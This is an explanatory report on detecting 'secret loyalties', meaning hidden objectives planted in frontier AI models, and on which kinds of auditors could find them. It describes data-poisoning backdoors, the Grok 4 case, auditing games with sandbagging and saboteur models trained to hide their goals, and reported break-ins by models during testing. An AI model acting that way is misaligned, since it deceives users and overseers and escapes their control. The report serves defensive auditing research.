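# Choosing trustworthy auditors for frontier AI developers

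## Secret loyalties and what an audit of training would certify

A secret loyalty is a trained disposition in an AI model to advance one actor's interests without disclosing this to users, operators or auditors. The person, company or state it serves is its beneficiary, which some papers call the "principal". Most of the concern is about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, because so many institutions rely on the same few products. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that US executive departments, congressional offices and the military all use them. A small bias in one model's answers would affect every office that used it.

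A secret loyalty is one kind of hidden objective, which is any undisclosed goal that training has put into a model. The online essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* sorts such goals by origin (planted by an attacker or emerging by accident) and by content (loyalty to someone in particular or something else). Origin and content can vary separately, so a model could end up favouring someone without anybody having planned it, as may have happened with the chatbot Grok 4 in 2025.

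### Biases, backdoors and loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sort subverted models into three types. They worry least about systematic ideological bias, such as a model that leans towards the Chinese Communist Party's positions whenever politics comes up. Because the bias appears across political topics, a tester can find it by asking many political questions many times. Deciding what a neutral answer would look like is harder, and they concede that government bias tests could easily become politicised for that reason.

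A basic backdoor stays dormant until the model meets a trigger, such as a phrase or a recognisable setting, so a test that doesn't include the trigger will not detect it. Backdoors already exist outside the laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator got one into DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, through text in public code repositories. It had no particular beneficiary, since anyone who knew about it could use it to get past the model's safety guardrails.

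A model with what Banerjee and Aarne call a sophisticated secret loyalty looks for chances to help its beneficiary in any situation, without needing a trigger, and chooses its own methods, much as a human spy would. Banerjee and Aarne consider this type the gravest long-term threat because a model that can plan its own deception can also behave well when tested.

The line between a backdoor and a secret loyalty is blurry. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish them by how capable the model is, and say the method of attack may be identical. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper by Kwon and colleagues for the machine-learning conference ICML, instead uses two scales, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. One scale runs from a narrow trigger to a model that constantly judges when to act, and the other runs from a single fixed action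 to a free choice of actions. On this view, a backdoor that does one specific favour for one hidden beneficiary is already a narrow loyalty.

Whether a model's loyalty is disclosed matters as much as what the loyalty is. A developer could write into its model spec, the document that describes how a model should behave, that the model must favour the developer's own products. Customers and regulators could read that and object. Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to handle open loyalties, whereas a secret one is hidden to avoid all three. An auditor looking for a secret loyalty also has a more tractable question than one looking for bias, because whether someone trained a model to favour an undisclosed party is a matter of fact that can be established without settling what neutrality means.

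### The training pipeline and who controls it

The training pipeline is the data, code, reward signals, checkpoints and staff decisions that turn a raw network into a released model. It starts with pre-training, in which the network learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it from the public internet. A data team chooses the sources and writes the filters, but people outside the developer wrote much of the text. Pre-training data is therefore the easiest part of the pipeline for an outsider to influence without breaking in, although the outsider cannot control what survives the filters. Spot checks offer little assurance, because an attack may need only a small number of documents. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by researchers at Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a simple backdoor into models of quite different sizes.

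Post-training uses much smaller, mostly private sets of examples to turn the text predictor into an assistant that has a certain manner and refuses certain requests. Company researchers and their contractors write or commission the examples. Training can also use ratings from ordinary users, so outsiders can have some influence at this stage. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this material less strictly than web data, because they expect attackers to come from outside.

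In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, the model tries out answers and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that score well. These scores, called reward signals, can come from human raters, automatic tests or another model. Whoever writes the raters' instructions or picks the grading model controls this stage, because those choices determine what counts as a good answer.

Engineers write the code that filters data, generates new data and runs the training, and a commit history records who changed which line and when. During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned). Developers log the model's error rate with each checkpoint, so crude damage to the weights shows up as a sudden jump in that rate. Banerjee and Aarne worry more that someone could replace the legitimate file with a different model,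 and they recommend cryptographic signatures on checkpoints to guard against this.

The system prompt, a text that the company or its customer places before every conversation, comes last. Product staff can rewrite it in an afternoon. It is not part of training, since it does not change the weights, but users cannot easily tell whether a behaviour comes from the prompt or from the weights.

Executives oversee all these teams and, according to Banerjee and Aarne, can often override security controls, justify unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. Junior engineers have less authority but more hands-on access, and fewer people watch what they do.

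### What outsiders could learn about Grok 4

In July 2025 Elon Musk's AI company xAI released Grok 4, and users soon noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinion before answering a political question. The data scientist Jeremy Howard examined one reply about Israel and Palestine and found that 54 of its 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The news site TechCrunch then got the same behaviour on several other controversial topics. The independent researcher Simon Willison reports in his blog post *Grok* (2025) that he reproduced it on his first attempt. He asked for a one-word answer on which side Grok supported in the conflict, and Grok ran a search restricted to posts from Musk's account.

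The Decoder (2025) reported that Grok 4's system prompt contained no official instruction to follow Musk's views. Within days, xAI explained the behavior in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. It said that when Grok is asked what it thinks, the model reasons that an AI has no opinions but also that xAI built it, so it searches for what xAI or Musk has said in order to match the company's line. xAI conceded that this was not the policy it wanted, changed the system prompt and published the details. The Decoder noted that the company also promised to fix the underlying model.

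That account is plausible. If it is right, Grok had an accidental loyalty, with a beneficiary who had not asked for it. But the account comes from the developer, and outsiders could not test it. They had Grok's answers, the reasoning it displayed and the prompt. Only xAI's internal records could show whether the training data or the reward signals had favoured agreement with Musk, and whether anybody had meant them to.

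The behaviour was not very secret either. "You can watch it literally do a search on X," Willison (2025) told the Associated Press. Howard's counting would not have worked on a model that gave Musk's views the same weight without running a visible search.

### The case for auditing data and code as well as the model

Three months before Grok 4 came out, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar asked for auditors to see records of this kind. Their report, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), examines how one person or a small group might use advanced AI to seize control of a state. Secret loyalties are one of its three main risk factors.

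They argue that a model that follows its spec in every test may do so because someone trained it to give that impression. They therefore want an alignment audit, an investigation into whether a model has hidden objectives, in which the auditor has comprehensive access to the model's internals and training data. Ideally the auditor would also get the code of the training algorithms, the code that generated the training data, the commit history behind that code, and other relevant logs. They reason that planting a loyalty may take very specific techniques, and that an auditor with the full record of data and code would spot those far more easily.

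Developers use their current models to help build the next ones, so a secretly loyal model inside the company could pass the loyalty on to its successors. Even if an army tests a system carefully before buying it, the test might come several generations too late. Audits therefore have to cover models that a company uses only in-house. Access alone may not be enough. If the developer's AI is much stronger than the auditor's, the developer could hide things the auditor can't find, so Forethought wants companies to share their AI research capabilities with auditors.

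The report prefers independent third-party auditors, to limit conflicts of interest. If a company refuses to give them full access, the report suggests using both an internal team with greater access and an outside auditor with less. This compromise is weakest in the case that worries Forethought most, a model secretly loyal to the company's own chief executive, because the internal team would work for that executive.

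The report acknowledges the objection that a leader determined to seize power could get rid of the auditors first. It responds that some safeguards, such as contract terms with a government, can't be changed without the other side's consent. It also predicts that many potential plotters would be opportunists who would act only if the chance were already there.

An auditor with all this access could certify which records it examined, that it found no sign of an undisclosed beneficiary in them, and that the released weights are the ones those records produced. This is narrower than certifying that the model serves nobody in secret. The claim about the weights needs a technical aid, and Forethought proposes taking a digital fingerprint of them immediately after training and storing it in several safe places, so that any later tampering can be detected. The fingerprint proves nothing about what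 happened before it was taken, and the certificate would not cover any records the developer held back. The auditor should probably also cover the system prompt and state what happens when it changes, given how quickly xAI rewrote Grok's.

### Reasons for doubt

As of early October 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a deliberately planted loyalty in a frontier model. Kwon and colleagues argue that the threat is serious. Their evidence is laboratory demonstrations and one deployed model that consulted a particular person's views.

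Anyone trying to plant a secret loyalty would face technical obstacles. Forethought judged in April 2025 that slipping one into a prominent system unnoticed would be "very difficult", because it would take a great deal of technical work and the deception models were then capable of was easy to discover. Banerjee and Aarne thought that current models still lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on someone's behalf, and they were unsure whether poisoned pre-training data could ever instil anything so precise. Training is also imprecise, so a model trained to favour one politician on one issue might end up favouring a whole class of politicians on everything, which people would notice. Months of ordinary training afterwards might wear the loyalty away. Whoever planted it would also want to check that it had worked, and those checks could leave traces in the logs.

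These obstacles may not last. Forethought's 2025 judgement relied partly on the number of people who would have to do the work or might notice it. Banerjee and Aarne mention that the creator of the programming tool Claude Code reported having AI write all of his code contributions in December 2025. As fewer people write the code, fewer will be in a position to notice something by chance. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic once AI matches human experts at AI research. Kwon and colleagues report that researchers can already train loyalties into open-weight models (models that anyone may download), and that auditors miss these loyalties when they can only put questions to the model.

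No one has confirmed a planted loyalty in a frontier model, though planting one is getting easier. The lack of confirmed cases would be more reassuring if more people had looked for them. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, no independent third party audits the models for hidden objectives that favour the US executive branch.

### Four suspects and four kinds of auditor

Someone has to have planted a deliberate loyalty, and there are four main suspects: a rogue employee, the company's leadership, a foreign government and the home government. (Banerjee and Aarne add terrorist groups, which they think less likely to succeed, and AI agents that tamper with the training of their successors.)

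Researchers disagree about who is most likely to plant a secret loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne rank nation-states first, citing their resources and their record of sabotaging nuclear and industrial systems, while Forethought ranks company leaders first. Much of the disagreement comes from imagining different futures. Forethought has in mind a company where AI has replaced most of the staff, so a chief executive could have a secret loyalty planted without any other human knowing. Banerjee and Aarne's list covers nation-states that want to undermine American AI, which leaves out the American government. The Foundation for American Innovation considers that government's influence. The executive branch buys the models, licenses exports of the chips they run on and enforces antitrust law, so a developer might try to please it without any official having to ask.

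An auditor is an outside body that checks a developer's claims against non-public evidence and reports a conclusion. An evaluator tests models or safeguards, and acts as an auditor only when it also checks the developer's claims. Either has a conflict of interest if it stands to gain or lose by what it concludes. Capture is the process by which an overseer comes to serve the party it oversees, or whoever controls the overseer.

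These problems depend on who the suspect is. If it is a rogue employee, the company's leaders want the culprit caught, and their security team, which knows the systems best, is a natural ally of any outside auditor. If the leaders are the suspects, the security team reports to them, and an outside firm also depends on them because they hired it and can dismiss it. A government agency seems a much better choice in that case. It also seems a good choice when the suspect is a foreign government, because it has every reason to find the intruder and may have intelligence that no private body could get. When the suspect is the home government, however, the agency answers to the suspect, which is why the Foundation for American Innovation wants an evaluator outside the executive branch. The auditor can't simply wait to learn which case it is in, because the cases can overlap. A foreign service may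 recruit the rogue employee, and an executive may be acting under government pressure.

Four kinds of organization could do the audit. Government safety institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test frontier models and may have access to classified information. Private evaluators are nonprofits and companies that test models, usually by agreement with the developer. Academic groups are university researchers, alone or in consortia, who study how to find hidden objectives and could apply their methods to a developer's models. International bodies would draw their staff and authority from several states, so that no single government controlled the result.

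## What an auditor must see to find a hidden loyalty

Researchers test auditing methods with auditing games, in which a red team deliberately trains a flaw into a model and a blue team tries to find it without knowing what the red team did. The teams can then check whether the blue team was right. Nobody can check an audit of a real suspect model this way, so the games are the best available evidence on how often an audit would succeed.

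### The game with four teams

The best-known game appeared in March 2025 in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, an Anthropic paper by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues. They gave a model the hidden objective of exploiting its reward model, the automatic grader that scores answers during reinforcement learning. Such a grader has biases, giving high marks for features that don't improve an answer. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), a paper on identifying what training changed in a model, the game involved 52 of these biases. Marks and colleagues also trained the model not to reveal its objective.

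*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four blue teams found the objective. *Diff Mining* notes that tens of researcher-hours were not enough for every team.

The planted objective had no beneficiary, so it wasn't a loyalty, but like a loyalty it was a single undisclosed goal behind many habits that looked unrelated. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, published in May 2026, describes a similar target, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motive led it to put chocolate in every recipe and ask for tips. A tester could notice both habits and still miss the motive. An auditor looking for a loyalty has the same difficulty, because one flattering answer about a company is weak evidence until they see that a dozen other oddities help the same company.

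Three out of four teams succeeding is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, and four attempts on one model can't yield a reliable success rate. The same people also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so Anthropic tried replacing them with AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times.

### Automated auditors

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, reports on an agent that played the Marks game. The agent could chat with the model, search the training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into something a person can read. It won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first guess. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the win rate rose to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning.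 The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so the figures may overstate its ability.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a benchmark of 56 models by planting each of 14 hidden behaviours in four different ways and training the models not to confess. One of the behaviours is a secret loyalty, a slight preference for Russia's geopolitical interests when a conversation turns to policy. The investigator, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, examines a model and then submits ten guesses. The scoring is generous, since one correct guess counts as a success.

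The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best extra tool, which had another AI model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

One of the 14 behaviours comes close to a narrow loyalty. The model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everybody else normally. Plain chat and tools that read the model's internals rarely exposed this. Making the model write the user's side of the conversation exposed it in 15 of 16 runs in one group of models and 14 of 16 in another. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated staff of different AI companies.

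Across the whole benchmark, tools that read the internals did worse than the best black-box tools, but results from April 2026 support demanding the weights. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the model's internal activity to make it more honest. The investigator found 83% to 91% of the hidden behaviours in the easier models with this method, compared with 42% to 44% without it and 35% to 39% with the benchmark's own honesty-steering tool, which needs the same access. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes training models to report what they have learned, and claims that this beats every earlier method on the benchmark. The early tools were probably the problem, and an auditor with the weights can examine them again when better tools arrive.

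### Harder and easier opponents

None of these agents faced a red team that adapted its models to beat a particular group of auditors. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up that contest in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a project that included staff of the UK's AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. The blue team of auditors received five models, of which two were sandbaggers and three were harmless. The red team had given some of its models odd habits to cause false alarms.

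After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It had wrongly flagged all three harmless models and missed a sandbagger. The referees then let the team train the models further, and after another 80 person-hours it had two right, still worse than guessing. Taylor and colleagues say the setup represents a malicious developer trying to fool evaluators, so it's the closest of these games to the case where a company's own leaders are suspects. However, the game tested for sandbagging rather than hidden loyalty, and results from one blue team can't establish a general detection rate.

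Extra training on a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance, whereas asking the question in different ways was unreliable. Harmless models sometimes improved with the training too, so the method still produced false alarms.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result. An Anthropic researcher, working with an automated auditor, correctly distinguished three saboteurs from two benign models within two hours. But nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide, and one wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

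Even so, the automated auditor alone found only one of the three. It had produced about 2,100 transcripts, and the averages and the summary report hid the incriminating ones. The human found them by reading the transcripts with the worst scores. An outside auditor who receives only a developer's summary could miss the same evidence, even if the developer is honest.

The games leave out the most important case, a capable model with a well-hidden loyalty to a real beneficiary. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that some open-weight models already have loyalties that black-box audits miss.

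### The records an auditor needs

Black-box access lets an auditor query a model and read its answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of evidence in AI auditing, treats this access as the minimum for any audit because the answers are concrete evidence about the system. But an auditor with only black-box access has to think of the question that would reveal a hidden loyalty. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) describes what more an auditor could do with access to the model's internals and information about how the developer built it.

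With access to the weights, an auditor can mount stronger attacks, retrain the model as Taylor's blue team did, and look for clues inside it. In Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark, some models had a hidden scepticism about AI regulation. On one of these models, the agent found the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone, and in 8 of 16 when it could also see which concepts were active inside the model. The improvement came because AI governance concepts kept appearing, which helped the agent choose what to ask about. An auditor cannot tell from the weights who put the behaviour there or why.

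To find a hidden loyalty, an auditor needs the training data and its provenance, the record of where each item came from. If a search turns up an implausible number of documents praising one company, provenance shows whether they came from the public web, a contractor or the developer's own staff. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record a stable address and a date for every web document and, for text written by AI, which model wrote it. Reading the data isn't enough, because trillions of words are too many to read and they know of no technique that detects the best-disguised poisoned material.

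Auditors should ask explicitly for the training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* uses "white-box access" to mean access to the weights, the training procedure and the source code, but typically not the training data. A contract that promises "white-box access" could therefore leave out the data that identifies the beneficiary of a hidden loyalty.

The code that generates training data can reveal intent that the data doesn't, because the examples may show only the desired behaviour while the instructions that produced them remain in the code. The filtering code matters too, since an insider could weaken a filter to let poisoned material through. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that developers plant known bad samples and see whether the filter catches them, and an outside auditor could run the same check.

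Checkpoints help an auditor work out when a hidden loyalty appeared. If a model begins to favour one politician between two checkpoints, the auditor knows which weeks of training to examine and which team to question. Checkpoints also let the auditor compare a model before and after a stage of training, which is the subject of *Diff Mining*. They don't provide a complete history, because saving everything at every step would take an enormous amount of storage. The auditor also can't simply repeat the training and compare results, because two runs of the same recipe don't produce identical models.

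Change logs connect those events to people. A good log records who altered a dataset, who approved a release, what tests they ran first and how they meant the model to behave. It must be stored where the company's own administrators can't rewrite it, or the culprit could alter it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends compute accounting, which means logging what a company's chips were used for. If a large block of computing time matches no declared project, there may be a model that the auditor hasn't seen.

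Finally, auditors need to learn what staff know but nobody wrote down. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors interview staff to learn how a company really makes decisions, rather than what its policies prescribe, and what incentives the people who wrote its documents had. For a loyalty audit, these interviews have to be private, because an engineer who received a strange request from the chief executive's office is unlikely to mention it with a company lawyer in the room.

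Companies will sometimes have good reasons to withhold records, such as privacy law or trade secrets. When a company refuses without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it, as financial auditing standards already allow.

### Checking that the public gets the same model

All these records describe the model the developer showed the auditor. Developers run many others, including research models, previews for partners and versions built for particular customers. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about the flagship product and miss a riskier system. A hidden loyalty could exist only in the version a government department uses.

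The simplest check uses a hash, a digital fingerprint of a file. Banerjee and Aarne propose that developers periodically compare the hash of the model they are serving with that of the approved one, ideally through a channel that the hardware enforces.

A matching hash doesn't settle everything, because the weights are only one part of what a user meets. The system prompt, the filters and the choice of which model handles which question can all change while the weights stay the same. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) adds another possibility, software that nudges the model's choice of words as it answers. The proposed test compares the public product with a trusted reference copy:

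Δ(x) = D(P_production(· | x), P_reference(· | x))

Here x is a prompt, each P is one system's probability distribution over possible answers, and D measures how far apart the two distributions are. A large Δ on questions about one politician and a small Δ on everything else would be a reason to investigate. The paper is conceptual and offers no evidence that any major provider does this. It also argues that an auditor cannot, in general, identify the cause of a difference from the answers alone, so the auditor would still need the configuration records.

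### The four AI Assurance Levels

Few audits would include everything above. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an auditor saw and how far to trust the conclusion. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which would presumably do some of the auditing. The paper's cost estimates in the table are rough, and its dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume that heavy investment started soon after January 2026.

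| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What it can still miss | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Query access to several versions of one system, some internal documents, the company's written statements, a few interviews | Any intentional concealment | Already in use |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to internals, samples of logs, subsets of the training data, computing records, interviews across departments | Long-running concealment, undisclosed training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
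| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All weights and training data, detailed logs, any decision, all relevant staff | Collusion between several parties, compromised monitoring or hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, the hardware itself, inspections at short notice | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

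An AAL-1 auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value, and its conclusion goes out of date quickly. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence it gathers itself. It repeats some of the company's tests and confirms that the audited model is the deployed one, so it can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results. It still assumes that its samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving it.

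Everything the company does is within scope for an AAL-3 audit, and the audit's conclusions should be very likely to be true. The paper concedes that someone who expects the company to exploit every opening still wouldn't rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high. AAL-4, which the paper compares to verifying an arms-control treaty, is for that person and should hold up against a rich company determined to cheat.

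They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. They set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, such as those that in the past year produced a system within three months of the leaders.

These recommendations are sensible for finding mistakes, but whether they are enough to find a hidden loyalty depends on who planted it. An AAL-2 audit might be enough if it was a rogue employee and the tampered data fall within the sample. If it was the company's leaders, AAL-2's assumption that the company is honest is false. AAL-3 is then the lowest suitable level, because it is the first that gives the auditor all the training data and allows them to investigate any decision. In January 2026, the paper described AAL-3 as very difficult at best and AAL-4 as infeasible, so the audit needed for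 the worst case did not yet exist.

### What a clean report is worth

Seeing the evidence is only part of an auditor's job, and a small calculation shows how much the other parts matter. The example is illustrative and its numbers are invented. Let r be the chance that, if a model really has a secret loyalty, the public hears about it from the auditor:

r = access × detection × candour × publication

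Access is the chance that the auditor gets the records containing the evidence. Detection is the chance that the auditor then recognises the loyalty. Candour is the chance that the auditor honestly reports what it recognised, and publication is the chance that the finding reaches the public without someone removing it. With values of 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, their product r is 0.39.

Suppose an informed observer puts the chance of a hidden loyalty at 5% before the audit, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. Among 10,000 such models, 500 would have a hidden loyalty, and the audits would expose 194 of them. The other 306 would be among the 9,806 models with clean reports, so a clean report lowers the observer's suspicion from 5% to 3.1%. In general, a starting suspicion p falls to p(1 − r) / (1 − pr), where r is the share of hidden loyalties that audits expose.

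Now suppose the auditor depends on the suspect, perhaps for its income or through shares in the company, and its candour drops to 0.1. Then r is 0.04, the audits expose only 22 of the 500, and a clean report lowers suspicion only to 4.8%. The observer learns almost nothing, even though the auditor saw the same records and was just as skilled.

Better tools would help this auditor little. If detection rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while candour stays at 0.1, suspicion after a clean report falls only to 4.7%. The same improvement is worthwhile for an independent auditor, because it lowers suspicion to 2.1%. But 0.6 may already be optimistic. If detection were 0.22, roughly the average on the hardest AuditBench models, even the candid auditor's clean report would leave suspicion at 4.3%.

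The example also assumes that every failure looks like a clean report to outsiders. If the published report showed a gap where somebody had removed a passage, readers would at least know to ask about it.

The assumption of no false alarms matters most when an auditor accuses a model, because it makes the accusation proof. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the independent auditor would accuse 95 innocent models alongside the 194 guilty ones, so an accusation would be right about two times in three. At 10%, it would be right about one time in six. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), which tests an automated auditor that looks for customers who misuse a developer's training service, reports catching 50% of attacks with a 1% false-alarm rate. Taylor's blue team, by contrast, began by accusing every innocent model it had. Training records could help to separate the guilty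 from the innocent, because a model can easily pick up a suspicious pattern of answers by accident, but someone has to write an instruction in the data-generating code to favour a named person.

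## Government safety institutes as auditors

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the UK's government safety institute in November 2023, and it is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The US institute, part of the Commerce Department, began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is also a regulator.

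### The case for a public auditor

"Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," Sunak told the New York Times, in a report that The Star reprinted as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). He thinks democratic institutions should check companies' work. In the car industry, for example, American government researchers already run crash tests, publish what they learn and set national safety standards.

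A government also knows things a private auditor can't. If a foreign intelligence service recruited an engineer at a frontier developer, an intercepted message might reveal it long before anyone noticed something odd in the training data. UK AISI is well placed to receive such a warning because it recruits partly from the intelligence agencies, and its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

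Taxpayers fund a public auditor, so the developer isn't its client and can't fire it. Elected politicians can also ask how it spends the money.

The biggest potential advantage of government safety institutes is compulsory power, the legal authority to demand access or documents without the developer's consent. Company leaders who had planted a hidden loyalty in a model would have strong reason to refuse the AAL-3 audit that their case requires, and only a state can overrule them.

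### Powers, money and access

Of the three bodies, only the AI Office can compel a developer to do anything.

| | UK AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Power over developers | None | None | Can demand documents, evaluate models, restrict market access and impose fines |
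| Money | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan spread over two years | Part of the Commission's budget |
| People | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of UK AISI's staff | Commission officials, with advice from a panel of 60 scientists |
| Access | Models before release, by agreement | Models before release, by agreement | Written answers to its requests so far |
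| Publication | Some research; much stays private | No model assessments since June 2026 | At first withheld the names of the companies it questioned |

The American institute, CAISI, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press puts this at about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, whereas Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says UK AISI has almost six times as much as CAISI. The figures differ mostly because of a loan that brings CAISI's money for the year to about $15 million. The £120 million increase for UK AISI, announced in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), would cover CAISI's annual appropriation for about sixteen years.

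Both institutes depend on agreements with developers. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. UK AISI has no regulatory power either, although it advises regulators and works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, and restrict their access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine for poor safeguards is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

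Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission require a provider to supply documents and any other information needed to show that it complies. A misleading or incomplete answer can lead to a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. The AI Office sent its first requests in late August. In one set, it asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, external evaluations and monitoring after release.

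In October the Commission confirmed that it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their models. During tests in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic then found three break-ins by its own models. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the Commission considered the companies' voluntary disclosures inadequate. So far it has only asked for information and hasn't found a breach of the rules.

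*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, although the Commission won't apply them during testing.

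This dispute matters for the in-house models that Forethought wants auditors to cover. If such a model is never sold and never escapes, the AI Office might have no authority over it under the official's reading. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A court may eventually have to decide which reading is correct.

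### Training data and tests for loyalty

None of the three bodies has announced that it searched a frontier developer's training data for a secret loyalty, or that it tested a released model for one.

UK AISI has the most relevant skills. Its staff took part in the sandbagging game that Taylor, Black and colleagues ran, and it studies whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour. But according to The Star, its researchers receive no information about how companies train the leading models. AISI says that its close work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches". These statements could both be true, since a company can explain its methods without handing over the data. But an explanation wouldn't help AISI much in detecting a loyalty that the company's own managers had planted in a model.

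The AI Office has asked about training data, but for a different purpose. In its second set of requests in August, it asked more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data to provide one and to explain how they follow copyright law. A newspaper might learn from a summary whether its articles are in the training data. But the summary wouldn't reveal a few hundred poisoned documents, and the company under suspicion would write it.

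CAISSI has published technical assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Anyone can download these models, so CAISSI can examine the weights without permission and could check them for loyalty to the Chinese state. It would still lack the training records, which are in China.

### CAISSI in 2026

In April the White House forced out CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company in February for refusing to loosen safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* summarises the Washington Post's account that the White House acted once it realised where Burns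 had worked.

White House officials then began to restrict what CAISSI could publish. In May they told it to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, according to people familiar with the matter. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, later told it to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out an executive order that President Trump signed in early June. CAISSI continued to evaluate models internally. These details come from *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times.

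In June the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. CAISI appears to have tested at least one of them days earlier, but Transformer concludes that its evaluations had little effect on the decision and that it resulted from a struggle between advisers with influence over the president.

Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the administration gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who runs the National Institute of Standards and Technology, became acting director while keeping his other job. That month the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, and left CAISI out of it. In August members of Congress started asking why the public reports had stopped.

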